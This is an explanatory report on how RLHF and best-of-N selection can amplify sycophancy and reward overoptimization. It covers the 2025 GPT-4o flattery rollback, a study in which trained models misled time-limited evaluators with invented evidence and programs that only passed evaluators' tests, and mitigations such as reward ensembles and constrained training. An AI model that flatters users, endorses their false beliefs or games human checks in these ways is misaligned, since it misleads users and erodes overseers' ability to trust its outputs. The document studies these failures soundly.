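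Shapira and colleagues point out that the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. They say this "effectively eliminates" the amplification, but that is true only of moderate optimization. If 0.1% of the starting model's answers agree with the user, the same half-point lead raises that share to 0.16% at β = 1 and to 13% at β = 0.1.

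### Rare answers at small β

The shares in the table move steadily in one direction because all answers of the same kind have the same score. If scores vary within each kind, sycophancy can fall and then rise as β shrinks, or rise and then fall. This happens because the exponential gives increasing weight to the highest scores, so a few very high-scoring answers can matter more than the average score of their kind.

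In another invented case, the model again starts from 20% agreement. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99% score 0 and the remaining 1% are charming enough to score 3, so agreeing answers average only 0.03. The share of agreement falls to 10% at β = 1, but it is 15% at β = 0.5 and 98% at β = 0.2, where almost all the agreeing answers are the charming kind. A developer who tested only β = 1 would conclude that preference fine-tuning with this reward model reduces sycophancy, and would be badly wrong about a run at β = 0.2.

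In the paper's counterexample, the rare high-scoring answers are corrections, so sycophancy increases under weak optimization and decreases under strong optimization.

A version of the theorem also holds for best-of-N sampling, with a power of each answer's rank replacing the exponential of its score in the covariance. Unlike the result for training, it describes best-of-N exactly and requires no assumptions about an optimizer. It also suggests a limit to best-of-N as a low-compute test of a reward model. In the example above, the charming answers make up 0.2% of all starting answers, so the best of 32 would agree with the user only about 6% of the time, and the best of 1,000 about 86% of the time. Tests that stop at N = 32 would show sycophancy falling and miss the later rise.

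### Where the reward gap comes from

Optimization can amplify a preference for agreement only if the reward already contains one. Shapira and colleagues trace this preference to the labellers. If the preference data are unlimited and fit the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing answer.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower mean reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the rest are so clumsy that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their mean reward is about 0.09 below that of corrections. Training at β = 1 still raises the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 25%, because it drops the clumsy ones and favours the persuasive ones. By the same formula,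 the share falls only if β is above about 10.

Real labellers do seem to like agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, and a logistic regression predicted the human choice from the results. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. A single feature changed the chance of winning by up to about six percentage points. Even if agreement won only 56% of comparisons and nothing else differed, the 20% in the earlier example would become 74% at β = 0.1.

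Answers usually differ in other ways too, and the labellers also favoured truthful ones. An answer that endorses a user's error fits their preference for agreement but not their preference for truth, so the regression does not show whether a reward model will score it above a correction.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that a labeller might prefer agreement because it seems kinder or because the labeller shares the user's mistaken belief. If the second reason matters much, people who rate answers to their own prompts should produce a more sycophantic reward than independent labellers would. They did not test this conjecture.

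### How often reward models favour agreement

To find out how common the gap is, Shapira and colleagues used questions from SycophancyEval, a test set released by Sharma and colleagues. Most of the questions come from TriviaQA and from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggests an answer but claims to be unsure of it. In others the user disputes the assistant's first answer and asks, "Are you sure?"

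For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters scored the answers. All three were trained on human comparisons.

The agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The figure was slightly higher when the user disputed an answer, and it was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

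Correction therefore scored higher on most prompts, but stronger optimization can still increase sycophancy overall. Suppose agreement starts at 20% on every prompt, and scores half a point higher than correction on 35% of prompts and half a point lower on the other 65%. Average agreement is then 19% at β = 1, 20% at β = 0.5, 28% at β = 0.2 and 34% at β = 0.1. It rises because agreement can fall by at most 20 points on the prompts where correction scores higher, but can rise by up to 80 on the others. A test at β = 0.5 would show no overall change, although agreement had doubled on about a third of the prompts.

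The 30–40% figure is uncertain because the two sets of answers came from different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for differences in length or tone. A reward model may have preferred an encouraging or confident style rather than agreement itself. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models favoured a direct wrong answer over the same answer with an expression of doubt, and that adding doubt to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. If the corrections in the sycophancy experiment were more tentative, some of the gap is due to that.

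The paper's prompts also include a version in which the user suggests the correct answer, and one example asks for the assistant's favourite colour. Agreeing with the user isn't an error in either case. If the count includes such prompts, it measures more than how often the reward favours false beliefs.

Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher mean reward, then applied best-of-N to answers from a supervised Llama 3 model that had not been instructed to do either. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where correction had.

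Because the same reward model measured the gap and chose the answers, some agreement between the two is expected. The experiment still adds evidence that a gap measured on one model's instructed answers carries over to another model's ordinary answers. The experiment did not vary β. A public PPO-trained version of the Llama model was more sycophantic than the supervised version, which fits the theory, but two points can't show how sycophancy changes between them.

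### Earlier tests against Anthropic's preference models

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had already measured how stronger optimization affects sycophancy. They used the reward model that helped train Claude 2, which had learned helpfulness from human judgements and harmlessness from AI judgements. For best-of-N, they drew up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. They also measured sycophancy in Claude 2 during its reinforcement learning, and in an earlier model trained against a different, 52-billion-parameter reward model.

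Their three measures cover different behaviours. Feedback sycophancy is praising a text more when the user likes it. Answer sycophancy is changing a factual answer to suit the user's stated belief. Mimicry is repeating a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet.

| Optimization | Feedback | Answer | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, Claude 2 reward model | Rose | Fell | Fell |
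| Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 reward model | Rose | No reported rise | Rose |
| Reinforcement learning, 52B reward model | Rose | Rose | No clear trend |

(The rise in feedback sycophancy under best-of-N is as Papadatos and Freedman (2024) describe it in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*.)

We would expect mixed results from the covariance theorem, since each behaviour has its own covariance with the reward. Mimicry is harder to explain, because it fell with best-of-N and rose with reinforcement learning against the same reward model. The different starting models may explain this, since the covariance depends on the starting model. Training on one prompt also changes behaviour on others, whereas the ideal solution treats each prompt separately. If agreeing raised the reward on the training prompts, the model may have started to agree on other prompts where it did not.

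The reward model may still contribute to sycophancy even when sycophancy falls. Sharma and colleagues repeated best-of-N with the same reward model after adding an opening exchange in which the user asks for a truthful answer. Without that exchange, the reward model consistently selected more sycophantic answers. They also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must account for part of it.

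In another experiment, they tested the polished sycophantic answers that matter when β is small. They wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains. For each, they generated 4,096 sycophantic answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The Claude 2 reward model preferred these answers to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more ordinary ratings might not remove the problem.

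Optimization against this reward model still helped when the starting model was sycophantic enough. The team told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25% when the team used an ideal scorer that always ranked truthful answers first.

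### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction to the reward. Among all models that agree with a false belief no more often than the starting model does, they find the one closest in KL distance to the ordinary result of training. It is the model that training would produce if the reward for each agreeing answer were lower by

λ = max{0, β · log(m₁/m₀)}

When agreement has a uniform lead of 0.5, λ is 0.5 at every β. The penalty cancels the lead, so the share of agreement stays at the starting model's 20%, and any sycophancy already in that model remains. Within each group, the answers have the same relative probabilities as under ordinary training.

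When scores are uneven, the right penalty depends on the KL coefficient, β. In the example with the charming answers, the formula gives no penalty at β = 1, 0.18 at β = 0.4 and 1.08 at β = 0.2. If a developer set the penalty at β = 0.4 and then lowered β to 0.2 but left the penalty at 0.18, the model would agree with the user 96% of the time. The penalty and β therefore need to be tuned together.

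A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper also derives a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs. The single λ keeps average sycophancy from rising but lets it rise on some prompts if it falls on others. Both versions require a detector for false beliefs and agreement during training. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit, and that optimization may exploit the detector's mistakes. They prove their result but do not train a model with the penalty.

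Papadatos and Freedman had tested a similar idea with best-of-N. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognize sycophancy from a reward model's internal activations, and subtracted a multiple of its output from the reward. They chose the multiple so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward among answers about the same poem. OpenChat-3.5, a language model, commented on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. When UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, selected the comments, they depended more on the user's opinion as N grew to 32. With the penalty, the influence of the user's opinion shrank. The probe's training data included feedback on other poems, so the experiment did not test it on an unfamiliar task. Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off with other aspects of performance for later work.

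A second reward model, Starling-RM, gave a different result. It learned from synthetic comparisons, and best-of-N against it reduced sycophancy even without the penalty. But when its developers trained OpenChat-3.5 against Starling-RM, the resulting model, Starling-LM, was slightly more sycophantic than the original. Best-of-N predicted the effect of training poorly here, as it did for mimicry in the Anthropic tests.

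Fein and colleagues found that newer reward models are still biased towards agreeing with the user. They tried to remove this bias by deleting a single direction from the reward model's final activations. This had worked for length and expressions of doubt, but it did not work well for sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman used a different method, leaving the reward model unchanged and subtracting a separately trained score, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But the newer result suggests that agreement with the user is harder to isolate than length, and that a detector that works on poems may fail elsewhere.

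### What a sweep scored by the reward would select

Under ideal training, selecting by mean reward again picks the smallest β, which is 0.1 in the half-point example, whichever kind of answer scores higher. The selected model therefore agrees with the user's error 97% of the time if agreement scores higher and 0.2% of the time if it scores lower, and nobody has examined which is the case. If the higher-scoring kind of answer earns 0.5 and the other earns 0, the selected model's mean reward is 0.49 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, so both runs would look successful.

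This conclusion depends on training getting close to the optimum. A sweep with an unstable optimizer or short runs may return a less sycophantic model, but only because training fell short.

The reward must also stay fixed. If developers collect new comparisons during training and update the reward model, labellers can mark down the answers that agree with the user, which have become common. But they have to notice the errors first, and the crowdworkers in the misconception experiment did not always notice them.

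## When user approval chose the model

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too heavily. A small group of users had tried this version before the release and liked it. In the sweeps described so far, the scores usually came from a reward model or a judge standing in for people, and they sometimes didn't match what people preferred. Here the approval came from people themselves, and they still liked a model that OpenAI did not want to keep.

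### Launch and rollback

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each update, it tests many small training changes separately, combines the promising ones into one model, and evaluates it for launch. The candidate changes for the April update included better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

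Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, chief executive Sam Altman announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and should reach paid users later that day.

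Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A test that counts only endorsements of false beliefs would miss much of this behaviour.

OpenAI ran its usual checks before the launch. Results were generally good in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to flatter users. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI launched the model because the users who tried it liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

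### The version called HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

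The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees told the reporters that this team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the testers had identified the fault by name, and the decision to trust the A/B test is harder to excuse.

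Like a sweep, the procedure compared many candidates and chose a winner by score. But neither account describes how the recipes differed. OpenAI describes a poor weighting of reward signals and a poor launch decision, and does not blame a KL coefficient or a learning rate. The case is therefore good evidence about selecting a model by approval, but it doesn't help a developer choose β.

The A/B test was a weaker check because its metrics overlapped with the training data. The update had been trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the test counted that feedback alongside side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Part of the selection score therefore measured what the model had just been trained to increase. The test was not wholly circular, since real users supplied fresh reactions. It showed that training had made people like the answers more, but not whether that was a good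 enough reason to release the model.

Besides thumbs data, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. Prerelease versions that relied heavily on user signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. The article describes GPT-4o in general, so these choices may not have caused the April problem.

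### Three changes that each look harmless

OpenAI tested its changes one at a time and then shipped them together. The formula for ideal training shows how this can go wrong even if every individual test is accurate. In an invented example, suppose that 20% of the starting model's answers flatter the user and that the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.5 points above a flattering one. Suppose also that three proposed changes each shift the total reward by 0.2 points in favour of flattery. With β at 0.1, ideal training gives these results.

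| Changes adopted | Lead of flattering answers | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0.2% |
| Any one | −0.3 | 1.2% |
| Any two | −0.1 | 8% |
| All three | +0.1 | 40% |

A developer who tested each change alone would see flattery rise by one percentage point and might well accept that in return for some other benefit. The model with all three changes flatters users 40 points more often, though the separate increases add up to only three. The shifts in reward add up, but the share of flattering answers depends on the exponential of their sum, and the third change takes that sum past zero.

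A larger KL coefficient would make such a surprise smaller. At β = 1, the same three changes would raise flattery only from 13% to 22%. But whether flattery rises or falls from its starting level would still depend on whether flattering answers score higher than other answers, which depends on how the developer weights the signals.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its changes combined like this. Even if they didn't, testing the parts separately can't replace testing the combined model. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, but didn't measure its sycophancy.

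### What OpenAI changed

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

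OpenAI later wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The most concrete evidence is in its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). OpenAI scored the new models' answers for sycophancy on conversations like those in ChatGPT and used the score as a reward signal in training. On an offline sycophancy test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paid users.

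The card doesn't specify whether the offline test used the same scorer as training. If it did, the improvement partly shows that the model learned to satisfy that scorer. The A/B figures come from users' own conversations, but OpenAI calls them preliminary and gives only relative changes. The card's section on sycophancy also gives no score at which OpenAI would have blocked the launch, so readers can't tell how its promise to block launches works in practice. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October, it added more evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

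Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, called GG. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said were too sycophantic, so the rollback did not eliminate the problem. Going back to an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Evaluators with three minutes

The GPT-4o case can't show how often approval and accuracy diverged, because ChatGPT's users had no answer key. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose two tasks where they could measure this.

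The first used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model saw two possible answers, chose one and wrote an argument for it. The second used APPS, a set of programming problems, each with about 34 tests that a correct program must pass. The group started from supervised 7-billion-parameter models and trained them with PPO.

For the questions, the group used two reward models, one trained on human evaluations of answers and arguments for this kind of task and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, there were too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so the group based the reward on how evaluators tested programs. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The group set the reward to 1 if a program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts,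 close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with human verdicts.

Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer, enough to read perhaps a fifth of the passage at an ordinary speed. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know which model they were judging.

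| Task and training reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than a coin toss. (The last column covers only questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong.)

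If correctness did not change, the first two columns of figures also show which outputs received the extra approvals. Approvals of wrong outputs grew by half the sum of the changes in approval and error, and approvals of correct outputs grew by half the difference. In programming, the two changes are almost equal, at 14.3 and 14.4 points, so nearly all the new approvals went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward on questions, evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong answers per hundred outputs and about 5 fewer correct ones. A developer choosing between the original and trained models by human approval would have picked the trained one in all three cases.

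The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, an average of 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't careless. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

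Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators accepted far fewer additional wrong outputs than after training on the human-like rewards. Selecting models by approval could have rejected these better ones.

The result is also relevant to the SimPO version of Gemma, which rose in the Chatbot Arena rankings. Arena votes are good evidence that people like a model's answers but weaker evidence that the answers are right, because they come from anonymous visitors who may spend only a minute on a comparison.

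### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that this experiment differed greatly from how companies train models. They had set out to build on the work and found problems in its code.

During training on the questions, the software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, according to GPT-4o. A model that answered every remaining question correctly and guessed the rest would be right only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for pure guessing. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. Models that Chandna and colleagues trained with the original code ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of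 the time.

They then gave the full story to both models, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and let the model reason before answering. When they used the reward model trained on Arena preferences, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model lacked the story because human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole text either. They answer that those judges had other aids. The original paper does not mention the missing text and presents its set-up as ordinary practice. The critics are persuasive on that point, because a company would normally regard such severe truncation as a bug.

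However, their own test covers only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. In a further run, they restored the truncation but kept the new model and the reasoning step. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so they count this run as free of reward hacking. That distinction is weak, because accuracy in the original experiment had fallen only from about 52% to about 50%. A model can become more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, and only human evaluators could have shown whether this one did.

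For programming, they found that training cut off about 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not retrain these models, so the programming result is in doubt but not refuted.

The human measurements remain valid for the models the evaluators saw. They show that approval can rise without a rise in correctness when the model can't find the answer and the reward doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed systems optimized on user feedback. They regard feedback from paid annotators as importantly different, so the GPT-4o update doesn't settle the dispute over the experiment.

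*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers related evidence, though it is not a replication. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language the study measured became more common. On political questions, weasel words increased by 9.8% and paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, by 4.1%.

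### Approval now and judgement later

In both main cases, the people who approved an answer might have judged it differently later. For QuALITY, the correct answers came from three to five people who had no time limit, so the comparison is between people in a hurry and people who had time to read. Most of the hurried evaluators would presumably accept the correction, since they wanted the right answer and were paid for finding it.

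Flattery is different because checking the response may tell the user nothing new. Someone who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant may already know that the chatbot says this to everyone. Their considered judgement is then about whether, on reflection, they want an assistant that behaves this way, which can't be checked against a correct answer.

Waiting longer before measuring approval does not necessarily help. Users have more time to reflect before coming back the next day than before clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote an OpenAI spokesperson who said that returning users show ChatGPT is useful. But HH won on daily return as well as on preference. People can come back because an assistant helped them or because it pleased them, and return counts do not distinguish between the two.

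It is also unclear what most users thought of HH on reflection. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who are not a random sample. The A/B testers may have been more representative, though they had less time to notice a pattern across conversations.

That uncertainty strengthens the objection that overriding users' preferences is paternalistic. OpenAI's employees had argued over this years earlier, when Replika was using the company's technology for AI companions, and some held that adults should be free to do as they liked. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. If OpenAI rejects what users choose in favour of what it believes they would choose on reflection, it may be substituting its own taste for theirs. Its Model Spec has a rule against flattery, but that rule is not evidence of what users would choose.

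The objection is weak where the user is mistaken about a fact. Someone who asks for a working program doesn't want a broken one that looks right, so rejecting a model for its hidden errors respects the user's request. The objection is much stronger for warmth and tone, where a developer can let people choose. OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, and by the end of November 2025, users could pick a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". Users who pick "friendly" know what they are asking for, unlike those who received HH as an unannounced default.

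The case for deferring to users' preferences is much weaker when someone is losing touch with reality, because preferring an assistant that always agrees may be part of the illness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was the default for only a few days, so that update alone can't explain these cases, and a news investigation cannot establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused.

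OpenAI also has an interest in what users prefer. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. A company that follows its users' choices may be respecting their autonomy or pursuing growth, and an A/B test of whether users return daily would favour the same model either way.

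## Selection rules that use a second measurement

OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o provided a second measurement from real people after training, but it counted some of the same thumbs-up clicks that training had rewarded. A second score is more useful the more its errors differ from those of the first. Several groups have proposed rules that use such a score to stop a run or choose its settings. The rules differ mainly in where the extra information comes from.

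### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task. If one of them overrates a strange answer by accident, the others may not, so their disagreement is a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r_k that the models give an answer:

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k

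worst case = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

uncertainty-weighted = mean − λ · variance

An invented example with five models and λ = 0.5 shows how they differ.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Strange, one model overrates it | 6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Strange, all five overrate it | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

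If just one of the five models overrates the strange answer, choosing by the mean score selects it, while choosing by either cautious score does not. If all five models overrate it, no way of combining their scores helps.

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues. They took their gold score from a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, and most of their proxy reward models had 44 million parameters. To simulate disagreement among people, they repeated the experiments with a quarter of the preference labels reversed.

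The best-of-N experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL distance of about 8.4. The gold score never fell as N increased under the two cautious rules, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold scores exceeded the average for single reward models by up to 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy labels.

PPO was harder to control, because without a KL penalty the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. With the ensemble, adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it without notably lowering the gold score. Stopping it with a single reward model took a β of 0.2, which lowered the gold score significantly. For their main comparison, Coste and colleagues picked each method's β by its final gold score, which a developer would not have. But the cautious rules matched or beat the single models at every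 β they tried, so the result doesn't depend on that choice.

A developer still can't choose β by the ensemble's score, because the proof that reward favours the smallest β holds for any reward, including the minimum of the five models' scores. The variance between the models' scores is more informative. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times when PPO maximized the mean, but only by about 20% when the reward penalized variance. A developer who trains on the mean could therefore log the variance and treat a rise as a reason to stop. If training penalizes the variance, a low value may only mean that the policy has found answers that all five models overrate.

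*InfoRM* (2024) proposes another warning sign, computed from a reward model's internal representation of the answers. The paper reports that this sign detected overoptimization on a wide range of datasets.

### When every member makes the same mistake

Coste and colleagues trained their five reward models from the same pretrained model on the same comparisons. Only the random seed differed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether that gives enough variety in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which produced 25 reward models for every task and size.

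The 25 models' accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons of summaries and of helpful answers had a standard deviation of less than one point. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave different answers the top score more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run scored each other's top answers too highly. So ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models.

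Even with the more varied ensembles, summaries became too long when the reward was for quality and too short when it was for factual accuracy, and the assistant overused stock formats. If the comparisons favour length, every model trained on them can learn the same preference.

The worst-case rule can also fail because each reward model's zero is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. The model with the lowest zero may then give the minimum score for every answer to a prompt, so the rule uses only that model's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues make the models' scores comparable by adding a small penalty during reward-model training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

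Most developers lack the resources to pretrain five models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that even fine-tuned ensembles take extra memory and computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less of both, including several output layers on one shared model. Ensemble members from the same pretraining run already share errors, so members that share most of their weights probably share more.

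### Holding the reward at a target

If a reward stops predicting quality above a certain level, training could aim for that level and stay there. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call this level a proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They tested the idea by training GPT-2, a small and old model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, the word-overlap score, measured against the real reply, and the other was whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They measured true quality with an average of other automated measures of wording and variety, without human judges.

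Training on each reward alone, with five seeds and no KL penalty, made the evaluation score rise and then fall. The two rewards are correlated, so raising one also moves the other, and the best pair of reward levels differed from the levels at which the score peaked in the separate runs. The best pair was taken from the highest point of a surface fitted to the results of all ten runs.

The main run then stays as close to the reference model as it can while holding each reward rᵢ at its target θᵢ. It does this with Lagrange multipliers μᵢ, which are weights that change during training:

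maximize −KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σ μᵢ · (E[rᵢ] − θᵢ)

A reward's multiplier rises while the reward is below its target and falls when the reward goes above it. In the version that did best, the multiplier can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down.

If there is one reward and the multiplier μ is positive, dividing this expression by μ gives the usual RLHF objective with β = 1/μ, plus a constant. In effect, the method searches for β automatically, and the developer supplies a reward level instead of a coefficient. In the three-answer example at the start of the report, a target of 1.60 would lead ideal training to β = 1, close to the best value for people.

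For comparison, Moskovitz and colleagues tuned ordinary PPO with fixed weights on the two rewards, using ten runs of 128,000 steps. They found that the best weights depend on how long training lasts. When they trained both methods for three times as long, the constrained method's evaluation score stayed steadier. Fixed weights set the direction of training, but until a run converges, its result also depends on the number of steps. The best weights may be the ones that bring the run near its peak score at step 128,000. If so, a sweep over weights partly tunes for run length, and a developer who reuses the weights in a longer run may train past the peak.

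The targets have to be fairly accurate. Targets 10% too low gave faster progress at first but a lower final score, and targets 10% too high also did worse. Finding the targets took ten runs before the main run could begin. To avoid those extra runs, Moskovitz and colleagues used Nelder–Mead, a standard search algorithm, to adjust the targets during a single run of 256,000 steps, a fifth of the steps in ten ordinary runs. This gave good results, though in at least one run the search settled on a local peak rather than the best one. They caution that so few pairs of targets were plausible that the search may have started with a good pair.

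All of this depends on the evaluation used to find the targets, which also produced the reported scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a learned reward model and again used a gold model to find the target. A developer without a gold model would need people to rate many checkpoints, and to do so again after every change of reward model.

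### Stopping when an outside score falls

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) monitors a separate evaluation, such as a benchmark, without changing how the model is trained. It stops an RLHF run after the evaluation score falls twice in a row, keeps the best checkpoint and releases the processors to other jobs on a shared cluster.

Zhang and colleagues tested the program on a simulated cluster of 64 GPUs, without training any language models. The simulation has 200 jobs, about 80% of them RLHF, and generates their training curves from formulas. In 60% of the RLHF jobs, the evaluation score peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then declines. In the other RLHF jobs, it rises with some noise until the end. The program receives only the evaluation scores, but Zhang and colleagues know the formulas behind them, so they can count its mistakes.

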